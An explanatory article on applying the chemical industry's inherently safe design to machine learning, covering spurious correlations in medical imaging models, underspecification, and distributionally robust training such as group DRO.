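# Inherently safe design for machine learning: robustness to uncertain data, interpretable models and causal variables

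## What inherently safe design means, in engineering and in machine learning

Inherently safe design is a safety engineering strategy that removes a hazard from a system instead of adding something to control it. The strategy developed in the chemical industry in the 1970s. In 2016 researchers proposed it for machine learning, in which computers learn from data how to make predictions. There, the hazard is a pattern that helps a model predict well on its training data but fails when people rely on it. Researchers have proposed three remedies: training models to withstand uncertainty about the data, requiring models that people can interpret, and excluding variables that do not cause the outcome.

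### The idea in the chemical industry

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, gave the idea its slogan, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", in a 1977 lecture published as an article in 1978. Flavell-While, in the profile *Trevor Kletz*, traces the article to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, the worst accident in the history of the UK chemical industry. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that the plant was so dangerous because it held a large stock of hot, flammable liquid under pressure, above its normal boiling point. When the liquid escaped, it turned to vapour and spray. The plant needed such a large stock because it oxidised liquid cyclohexane, only a little of which reacted on each pass, so it had to recirculate the rest many times.

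A badly engineered bypass caused the leak. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, accept this but note that the consequences would have been much less severe with a smaller stock, a cooler liquid or a more distant control room. A smaller stock would have helped whatever had started the leak. Much of the attraction of Kletz's approach is that the designer does not have to foresee the particular failure.

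The approach depends on a strict sense of the word "hazard". Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, uses the chemical industry's definition, an inherent physical or chemical characteristic that has the potential to cause harm. Chlorine gas is toxic to breathe, and no alarm or valve changes that. To get rid of the hazard, an engineer has to change the material or the conditions of its use, and Hendershot gives four ways to do so:

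- Minimise: keep less of the hazardous material. A European company that had stored many tons of toxic phosgene built a continuous process that made phosgene only when the next stage of production needed it.
- Substitute: use something less dangerous. A municipal swimming pool can disinfect its water with a solid chlorinating agent instead of cylinders of chlorine gas.
- Moderate: use the material in a milder form or under milder conditions. In one plant, replacing pure ammonia with a 28 per cent solution in water cut the distance that a hazardous cloud could drift after a leak, by a factor of up to ten.
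- Simplify: strip out complexity that invites human error. As early as 1828 a railway pioneer wanted simpler controls on steam locomotives, because drivers made mistakes with complicated ones.

An add-on safeguard controls a hazard but leaves it in place. Hendershot's example is a lawn mower with several such safeguards. A metal deck around the blade keeps feet away from it, a "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle, and training persuades the operator to wear steel-toed shoes. The mower still has a sharp spinning blade, whereas a string trimmer has no blade. Kletz made the same distinction. He denied that fire insulation was inherently safe, even though nobody needs to switch it on, because it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn avoids this problem.

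Kletz wrote that inherently safer designs do not guarantee absolute safety. Hendershot (2012), in *Inherently Safer Design: The Fundamentals*, a primer for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, adds that a process can be inherently safer only with respect to a specific hazard, or perhaps several. The primer gives gasoline as an example of the strategy's limits, since nobody can remove the flammability that makes it dangerous without also making it useless as a fuel.

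### Four kinds of safety measure, and two kinds of ignorance

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the literature and sorts them into four categories, which the machine learning researchers later adopted. Inherently safe design excludes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship builder can use a nonflammable gas rather than install apparatus to stop hydrogen from igniting. Safety reserves are spare strength, as when an engineer designs a bridge to bear twice the greatest load it will carry. Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it stops working, as when a fuse blows or a train halts because the driver has let go of the handle. Procedural safeguards, such as audits, training and posted warnings, lie outside the core design.

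The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that engineers need all these measures because they can rarely calculate how likely each failure is and spend their money accordingly. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) uses a distinction from decision theory between risk, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, and uncertainty, where they are unknown or known too imprecisely. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, while someone choosing between two dinner parties faces uncertainty and may not even be able to list what could happen. Hansson thinks that nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty, and that people who treat the probabilities as known are simplifying the problem.

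Engineers face many uncertainties that they cannot quantify. A manufacturer may know the failure rate of a component from long experience and still not know whether the rate applies in a new machine. People also react to a design in ways that no one can put a number on. Drivers with better brakes, for example, have driven faster or braked later. And a design may always fail in a way that nobody has thought of.

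Hansson's best argument is a thought experiment in which a shipbuilder produces a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts calculate that sinking is so improbable that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved, money that would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson holds that a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway, because the calculated probability doesn't account for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong, and such a mistake could be disastrous.

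So safe design has to reduce both risk and uncertainty. Hansson concedes that reducing uncertainty is, strictly, a goal about knowledge and not about harm, but he argues that a designer who picks the option with less uncertainty about its dangers keeps the risks within stricter bounds. His examples are safety factors and lifeboats. He does not discuss the removal of hazards in this light, but the same reasoning applies. The builder of the airship without hydrogen no longer needs to estimate how often sparks occur near the gas bags, and so cannot be harmed by a wrong estimate.

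"Inherently safe" refers to a way of dealing with a hazard and does not guarantee that a system will cause no harm. In the encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering*, Hansson distinguishes absolute safety, the certainty that no harm will occur, from relative safety, which makes harm unlikely, and says that engineers only ever achieve the relative kind. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise rejects the idea that a system is simply safe or unsafe.

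### How a model learns, and what the training formula leaves out

Most of the debate about inherently safe models concerns supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples that come with the answers. Each example in this training data consists of features, the facts available when someone wants a prediction, and a label, the answer. For instance, a team at IBM wanted to predict which employees would resign within six months. The features came from human resources and pay records, and the label recorded whether the employee had resigned. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes the project, which contains a good example of the hazard.

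A model is a function $h$ that takes the features $x$ and returns a prediction $h(x)$. A loss function $L$ scores each prediction against the true label $y$. For a numerical prediction the score might be the squared error, $(h(x)-y)^2$; for a yes-or-no prediction it might be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of the model is its expected loss over the distribution $f_{X,Y}$ from which features and labels come:

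$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y)]=\int\!\!\int L(h(x),y)\,f_{X,Y}(x,y)\,dy\,dx$$

Nobody knows $f_{X,Y}$, so nobody can compute this integral. What the developer has is a training set of $m$ examples, and the average loss on those examples serves as a stand-in:

$$R^{emp}_m(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(h(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard principle of training, picks the function that makes this average smallest from a permitted set. If one candidate rule misclassifies 80 of 1,000 employee records and another misclassifies 60, their empirical risks are 0.08 and 0.06, and ERM picks the second over the first. As $m$ grows, the empirical risk provably converges to the true risk for all the permitted functions at once, as long as the set of functions is not too rich and the examples come from $f_{X,Y}$. When examples are few, developers restrict the set of functions or penalise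 complicated ones, a refinement called structural risk minimisation.

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) argues that ERM deals with risk but not with uncertainty. The training examples may come from a different distribution than the cases the model will be used on, a problem called distribution shift. Sometimes no one can know which distribution the examples came from, so the usual statistical corrections for shift can't be applied. Even when the distributions match, some regions may contain hardly any examples. The IBM data, for example, could include only one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. The prediction for such a person would depend almost entirely on the assumptions built into the type of model rather than on evidence.

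Varshney makes two further criticisms. The theorem above applies to large numbers of cases, but a hospital may use a model on only a handful of patients, whose actual losses can be far worse than the expected loss even if the model is the best possible. The loss function also measures the distance between predicted and true values rather than harms such as death, injury or a ruined livelihood. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still describes average performance as the typical but inadequate measure in safety-critical fields.

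### The engineering scheme applied to machine learning

Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety in machine learning as the minimisation of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, including ignorance of the right probabilities. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if it is severe enough to exceed some threshold. Developers can use this threshold to decide where empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is good enough. Varshney places medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing above it, and a web portal's choice of top news story below it. The portal can learn from billions of clicks and its mistakes matter little, so minimising average loss is acceptable there. The high-stakes uses tend to have less representative data as well as more serious errors.

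A weakness of the definition is that epistemic uncertainty, unlike risk, is described only in words and has no formula, so it is hard to check that a developer has minimised it. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probability, but they follow Möller and Hansson in keeping risk and epistemic uncertainty separate. Later researchers have tried to define epistemic uncertainty mathematically. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* represents it by a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that are plausible on the evidence.

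With the definition in hand, Varshney and Alemzadeh find a counterpart in machine learning for each of the four engineering categories.

| Category | In engineering | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can interpret; features that have a causal relation to the outcome |
| Safety reserves | A bridge that can bear twice its load | Training against the worst case among possible distributions; a cap on how much worse one group may fare than another |
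| Safe fail | A fuse or a safety valve | A "reject option": the model gives no prediction and a person decides |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training, warnings | Software that guides its users; open code and open data |

They want inherently safe design to make models robust when the training data do not match the conditions of use. The training set may contain biases that the user does not know about and that will be absent later, and complex models such as deep neural networks can use those biases to reach high accuracy. They classify formulas that address this mismatch directly, by minimising the worst case over possible distributions, as safety reserves. This makes sense because a model with a reserve can still rely on the doubtful pattern, just as a bridge with extra strength still carries the load. They name two routes to inherently safe design, interpretability and causal variable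 selection.

An interpretable model is one whose actual decision rule a person can read and follow. The developer can then find any part of the rule that reflects a quirk of the data and remove it. A team at IBM did this with a model that predicted employee resignations. The team had insisted on a readable model, a set of rules derived from decision trees. From the rules, they saw that some of the predictive features reflected a contract under which employees of a company IBM had acquired agreed to stay for a fixed period. The pattern predicted resignations in the historical data but would not hold in future. Varshney and Alemzadeh credit the discovery to the model's readability. They do not extend that credit to explanations produced afterwards for an opaque model, because such an explanation is not the rule that generates the predictions.

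Here, a variable is a cause if changing it would change the outcome. Causal variable selection admits only features that are causally related to the outcome, on the view that features merely associated with it are not part of what Varshney and Alemzadeh call the true "physics" of the system. At IBM, causes also mattered because managers meant to act on the predictions, for example by raising salaries, and a raise keeps people only if pay is among the reasons they leave.

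*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) uses the term differently. It applies "inherently safe model" to techniques for models that are free of error, or verifiably so, in their intended domain, and it puts robustness to distribution shift in a separate category. This is a far more demanding idea than Kletz's, since he wanted to remove particular hazards from a plant and never supposed that the plant would then run without error.

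### The argument in premises

Varshney and Alemzadeh present their case in a few paragraphs of prose. Set out as an argument, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Some of the patterns that a model can learn from its training data are hazards: they will not hold in use, and reliance on them can lead to harm.
2. Developers can find these patterns, or rule them out, at design time.
3. Excluding them lowers epistemic uncertainty about harm.
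4. The gain in safety is worth the loss of accuracy.

Conclusion: where errors can do serious harm, developers should build models that exclude such patterns, and the models will be safer for it.

The IBM rules show that hazardous patterns exist, but one case cannot show how common they are or how much damage they do. Some hazards also come from something other than a bad feature. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that allocated care to high-risk patients and used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias and still missed the problem. Removing features would not have fixed it, because the fault was in the label.

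The engineering analogy is weakest on the claim that developers can find the hazard in advance. An airship's builder knows there is hydrogen on board, and a chemical company has an inventory, but a trained model comes with no list of its dangerous patterns. With an interpretable model, someone has to look at a rule and recognise that it will not last, which takes knowledge that the data do not contain (at IBM, knowledge of an acquisition and its contracts). With a model restricted to causal variables, someone has to know which variables are causes. Both approaches may well be an improvement, but they still require people to identify the hazard, relying on their own knowledge instead of the data.

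Varshney and Alemzadeh assert that exclusion lowers uncertainty but offer no experiment to support this. Their own work on loans for solar panels in rural India suggests one way it could fail. The applicant's surname was a strong indicator of religion and caste, and using it raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair. They warn that dropping the surname does not ensure fairness, because other features may be correlated with it. An unreliable pattern can likewise stay in the model through other features after a developer deletes the variable, whereas replacing hydrogen with helium removes the hazard itself.

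Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that their restrictions may reduce accuracy when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Kletz could often offer his industry savings along with safety, since smaller inventories need smaller and cheaper equipment. Machine learning has no comparable general benefit, because ERM selected the pattern for its usefulness on the training data. The same property makes the pattern useful and hazardous, as with gasoline. But the ordinary accuracy test overstates the loss because it counts correct predictions from a pattern that will fail later. A model without the pattern can therefore score lower on the test but be more accurate in the clinic. Whether it is more accurate is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between applications.

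Kroll and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They agree that designing a system without points of hazard is better than controlling them, and they complain that AI research neglects this approach. But they regard safety as a property of the whole system, including the organisation that runs the model and the people who act on its output, and point out that accidents happen even when every component meets its specification. They see robustness as a property of one component, which is necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. Varshney and Alemzadeh would probably not object, since they also describe models as parts of larger social and technical systems. Still, this view of safety means that the four premises can only give a model one fewer way to cause harm.

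## The hazard: patterns in training data that fail in use

The argument for inherently safe models assumes that some patterns in training data are hazards. Medical imaging provides good evidence of this because hospitals differ in their patients, machines and habits. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana.

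### What can be uncertain about the data

Distribution shift between hospitals can be large. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays but in 1.2 per cent of the NIH's and 1.0 per cent of Indiana's. Training data may also miss parts of the input space. All the Indiana patients were outpatients, so a model trained on their X-rays would have no examples of people too ill to leave hospital.

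Labels can be wrong. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in a public Spanish collection of chest images. Values can also be missing. The Indiana files gave the patient's sex for only 1,122 of 3,807 images. The data may also omit a variable that matters. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from a patient's history and symptoms, which an X-ray does not contain.

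Researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Let $X$ be a chest X-ray, $Y$ whether the patient has pneumonia, $e$ the hospital that supplied the training data and $e'$ the hospital that uses the model. The formulas below follow *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025).

- Label shift: $P^{e}(Y)\neq P^{e'}(Y)$, while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. Pneumonia is rarer at the new hospital, but infected lungs look the same there.
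- Covariate shift: $P^{e}(X)\neq P^{e'}(X)$, while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. The new hospital takes more of its X-rays at the bedside with portable scanners, so its images look different, but any given image implies the same probability of pneumonia.
- Concept shift: $P^{e}(Y\mid X)\neq P^{e'}(Y\mid X)$. The same image now implies a different probability. This can happen through labelling alone. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospital systems applied.

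These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule $P(Y\mid X)$ is proportional to $P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$, so when a disease becomes more or less common, the chance that a patient who tests positive has it also changes. For example, Zech and colleagues took a network trained at the NIH and set its threshold at each hospital to catch about 95 per cent of pneumonia cases. It flagged roughly 80 per cent of patients without pneumonia both at Mount Sinai and in Indiana, but 40 per cent of the flagged patients at Mount Sinai had pneumonia, against 1.2 per cent in Indiana. Real shifts often combine several categories, and a change in a hidden confounder can produce all of them at once.

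### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the outcome that holds in the training data but can vanish or reverse in use. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, make this precise by splitting the features into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$, such that

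$$P^{train}(x^c\mid y)=P^{test}(x^c\mid y),\qquad P^{train}(x^s\mid y)\neq P^{test}(x^s\mid y).$$

A standard example is a model that mistakes a cow on sand for a camel because the camels in its training photographs stood in deserts. The animal's shape is the core feature and the sand is the spurious one. In a chest X-ray, cloudy patches in the lungs would be core features. A spurious feature might be the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, because its appearance varies between hospitals.

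Spurious correlations differ from both noise and overfitting. Random typing errors in a patient's age have no relation to pneumonia, and their effect averages out as the data grow, whereas more data from the same hospitals only makes a spurious correlation look more certain. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training examples, so it does badly on new examples from the same source, and an ordinary test on held-out data reveals the problem. The same test doesn't reveal a spurious correlation, because the correlation does hold in that source.

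Other biases persist in use. The care-allocation model that used past spending to measure illness had the same fault in training and in use, so it did harm without any shift in the data. Some cues are reliable in some settings but not in others. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and Pedersen and colleagues cite a network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.) A model that relies on drains could work in many hospitals and still fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without them.

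### Networks that recognise the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia, using pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The AUC was also much lower within each hospital, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The network probably ranked most of Mount Sinai's patients above most of the NIH's. This would raise the pooled AUC, because most patients with pneumonia in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

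A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from these two sites, which shows only that the images contain this information. To test whether a pneumonia network would rely on it, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals while holding the overall rate at 5 per cent. When the rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on X-rays from Indiana.

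This is strong evidence that the network exploited the link between hospital and disease, since the experiment varied little else. The drop in performance in Indiana is harder to measure, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. Networks trained at a single hospital also did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospital, so a network can fail at a new site but does not always do so.

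Networks developed since 2018 can still learn patterns that fail in use. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, trained networks to tell two types of lung cancer apart on microscope slides from several medical centres. They first left one centre out of training, then added its slides for only one of the two cancer types. Adding these slides should not make a network that has learned the biology worse at recognising the other type. In one test on slides from Johns Hopkins, however, the error rate on the other type rose from 0.14 to 0.71, averaged over five runs. The network had apparently learned to associate the look of Johns Hopkins slides with the one cancer it had seen there.

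The added slides also made one cancer type more common in training, which by itself would push predictions towards that type and could explain part of the rise. The effect also varied considerably. In one test on another centre's slides, the same kind of network went only from 0.63 to 0.70.

Larger models trained on broader data are also affected by differences between medical centres. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which developers pretrain on large collections of slides and then reuse for many tasks. Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, and similar images should get similar numbers. For each image, the researchers took the 50 nearest neighbours and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same medical centre. Only one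 model scored above 1, at 1.2. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even in models where biology usually matters more than the medical centre, the centre matters more for some images.

Many developers would not notice if their model relied on a pattern that fails in use. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images, and could confirm a test on independent outside data in only 173.

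### Many models fit equally well

In the pneumonia experiment, the spurious cue raised accuracy on the training distribution, and standard training favours any cue that does so. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. These marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model on such data has to use them.

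D'Amour and colleagues argued that many failures have another source, which they called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same accuracy on held-out data. These models may behave very differently once the data change, and the procedure has no way to select the ones that will stay accurate.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which infected people transmit a disease at rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ fits the early counts, and so does $\beta=0.45$ with $D=4$. But at the peak, about 30 per cent of the population would be infected at once with the first pair of values, and about 12 per cent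 with the second.

Neural networks have millions of such undetermined quantities. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the network's starting values and the order of its training examples. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the test images. Ten copies of a network for diagnosing eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

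Newer and larger models show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed. The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the kind used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The model that scored best on the first set scored worst on the second. More varied training data reduced the seed's effect on differences between demographic groups but did not remove it.

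Trading accuracy for safety may be unnecessary when a problem is underspecified. In a structural failure, a model without the spurious pattern must score lower on the ordinary test. In an underspecified problem, some model may score just as well without relying on the pattern. That model is hard to find, because its test score doesn't distinguish it from models that do rely on the pattern.

### Why confidence does not reveal the hazard

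If developers leave a spurious pattern in the training data, the reject option can fail to send the cases it affects to a person, because the model may be confident even when the pattern misleads it. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can happen. The paper studies active learning, in which a developer saves money by labelling only the examples expected to teach a model most, usually those on which it is least certain.

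The demonstration uses two features. The label is 1 when the invariant feature $a_{inv}$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. The spurious feature $a_{sp}$ has no effect on the label but usually rises and falls with $a_{inv}$ in the training data. The classifier draws a line between the two classes, and its confidence grows with distance from the line. The line is tilted because most training points lie along a diagonal.

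Suppose the classifier predicts 1 whenever $a_{inv}+a_{sp}>0$. A point with $a_{inv}=1$ and $a_{sp}=-4$ belongs to class 1, but the sum is −3, so the classifier puts it in class 0. It is more confident in this mistake than in its correct answer for a typical point such as $a_{inv}=0.5$ and $a_{sp}=0.5$, where the sum is 1. The worst mistakes lie far from the decision boundary, in a region with almost no training data. Varshney and Alemzadeh had already warned that distance from the boundary means little in such regions, and advised sending any case with a rare combination of features to a person, however confident the model is.

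A model's confidence can still be useful when averaged over a whole source of data, such as a hospital. The average can show that a hospital is unfamiliar even when confidence in a single image is misleading. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues averaged uncertainty over each source and requested labels from the most uncertain one. On images of lymph nodes from five hospitals, this took about 66 labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy at the hospital where the model was least accurate, compared with about 370 when requesting labels for the most uncertain individual images. The method helps only if someone has recorded where the images came from.

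### A hazard relative to what?

Barsbey and colleagues define spuriousness by comparing two distributions, so no feature is spurious in itself. If Mount Sinai and the NIH had used the pooled pneumonia network only on their own patients, and their pneumonia rates had stayed the same, the AUC of 0.931 would have reflected its real performance. The hospital cue therefore may not seem like a hazard in the model itself.

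The chemical industry's definition of a hazard requires only the potential to cause harm, so chlorine is a hazard even when nobody is breathing it. A model's reliance on a cue is a hazard in the same sense. It is a fixed property of the model, whose prediction $h(x^c,x^s)$ changes when $x^s$ changes, even if $x^c$ stays the same. A developer can check for this by editing the metal token out of an X-ray and running the model again, without knowing where the model will be used. Whether the reliance causes harm depends on where the model is used.

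An airship builder knows there will be oxygen for hydrogen to burn in, but a model developer often cannot tell whether the link between a cue and a disease will change. It can change even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency department X-rays from ward X-rays without error. The emergency department and the wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. If the hospital swapped the scanners, a model that relied on differences between their images to predict pneumonia would be wrong about both groups.

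A pattern in a model is a hazard only with respect to a stated range of uses. A developer who removes cues that identify the hospital can reasonably claim that the model is safer to use at other hospitals or after a change of equipment. If the model is only ever used under the conditions in which it was trained, removing those cues may reduce accuracy without improving safety.

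## Training a model to withstand uncertain data

Developers often cannot tell which patterns in their training data will fail in use, but they may know how the cases in use could differ from those in training. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses that knowledge. The developer specifies a set of distributions that might occur in use, then trains the model to minimise its highest expected loss across that set.

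### Preparing for the worst distribution

ERM minimises the average loss under a single distribution. DRO replaces that distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$, the uncertainty set:

$$\min_h\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}[L(h(X),Y)]$$

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu et al., 2016) describes this as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner proposes a model $h$, and the adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which $h$ does worst, so the learner should propose the model that does best in its worst case. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the adversary has no choice and DRO is the same as ERM.

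One way to choose the set is to divide the training data into known groups and let their proportions vary. This is group DRO. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form the groups by combining the label with a feature that they suspect of being spurious. For the pneumonia network trained at Mount Sinai and the NIH, this would give four groups: patients with and without pneumonia at each hospital. The set contains every mixture of the four. The worst mixture can always consist of a single group, because an average cannot exceed its largest member, so the problem becomes

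$$\min_h\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_g}[L(h(X),Y)]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group $g$. A network that recognised the hospital instead of the disease would do badly on NIH patients with pneumonia. They were rare in the training data, so ERM would hardly notice, but group DRO gives them as much say as any other group.

A group's size in the training data can be an accident of how people collected the data. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of medical tests they have had. The group sizes reflect how often doctors ordered each combination, which can change with medical practice.

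A small example shows how the two training principles can disagree. Suppose that two groups make up 90 and 10 per cent of the data, and that a developer has to choose between two models with these error rates:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 30% |
| Model B | 6% | 10% | 6.4% | 10% |

ERM picks A and group DRO picks B. The smaller group's share of cases in use, $s$, determines which model makes fewer mistakes. The average error in per cent is $2+28s$ for A and $6+4s$ for B. The two are equal at $s=1/6$, and B has the lower average error when $s$ is larger. If the share stays at 10 per cent, choosing B results in 1.6 more mistakes per hundred cases.

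### How large to make the set

A developer who thinks some mixtures too far-fetched can limit how far the group shares may move. Hu and colleagues measure the movement with an f-divergence, a family of distances that compare two distributions through the ratio of their probabilities. For one member of the family, the Pearson divergence, and a moderate limit $\delta$, they show that the worst-case error is

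$$R(h)+\sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_g p_g\,(R_g(h)-R(h))^2}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training data, $R_g(h)$ is the error in that group and $R(h)$ is the average error. The second square root is the standard deviation of the error across groups, so the formula penalises uneven performance. The standard deviation is 8.4 percentage points for model A and 1.2 for model B, which makes their worst-case errors $4.8+8.4\sqrt{\delta}$ and $6.4+1.2\sqrt{\delta}$. DRO picks B once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.05, the point at which the set begins to include distributions with more than a sixth of cases in the smaller group. With a smaller $\delta$ it picks A, and the developer might as well have used ERM.

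The uncertainty set can also be too large. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a wide ball around the training distribution can include implausible distributions, and that a model trained to withstand them will perform needlessly poorly on realistic ones. Hu and colleagues proved that, in classification, DRO may return the ERM classifier when the adversary can reweight individual cases instead of whole groups.

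The two models above show why. Suppose that the adversary may triple the weight of any case, and that the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The adversary will triple the weight of the mistakes, whichever group they come from. The worst-case error is then 14.4 per cent for A and 19.2 per cent for B, so DRO picks A, as ERM did. Hu and colleagues proved that, with f-divergences, the model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst-case error has reached 100 per cent.

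In practice, developers train with smoother losses because a count of mistakes is hard to minimise directly. Hu and colleagues found that this doesn't fix distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, DRO still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and two classes, it amounts to empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with a loss that penalises large errors more heavily, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The problem is less severe when a model predicts a number, since the developer can then use the same loss in training and testing.

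The remedy is to let the adversary reweight only groups of cases, which requires the developer to specify how the data might shift. On a dataset of letters, Hu and colleagues let the proportions of the classes change and measured the worst-case error of three linear classifiers. It was 36.6 per cent with ERM, 34.7 per cent when the adversary in training could reweight individual cases and 22.5 per cent when it could reweight only classes. The last classifier had a higher ordinary error than ERM, at 19.3 per cent against 14.3 per cent. On a dataset of satellite images, the group version raised the ordinary error from 25.2 to 32.2 per cent without reducing the worst-case error, so robust training can reduce accuracy without making a model more robust.

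### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues train the learner and the adversary together. Their algorithm stores a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a group at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\times\text{loss})$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
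4. Adjust the model's parameters in the direction that reduces the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

If two groups each have a weight of 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the loss is 2, the chosen group's weight rises to $0.5\times e^{0.2}\approx0.61$. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.55 and 0.45. A group on which the model keeps failing gains weight until the model improves on it. An earlier algorithm gave all the weight to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data. It requires a group label for every training example, but not for the cases on which the model is later used.

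Group DRO alone may achieve very little with a large neural network. Such a network can fit every training example, including the few in the smallest group, so the loss is close to zero in all groups and there is no bad group to emphasise. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the people with blond hair are men. ERM and group DRO reached almost perfect accuracy on every group in training, but both scored only 41.1 per cent on the worst group in testing.

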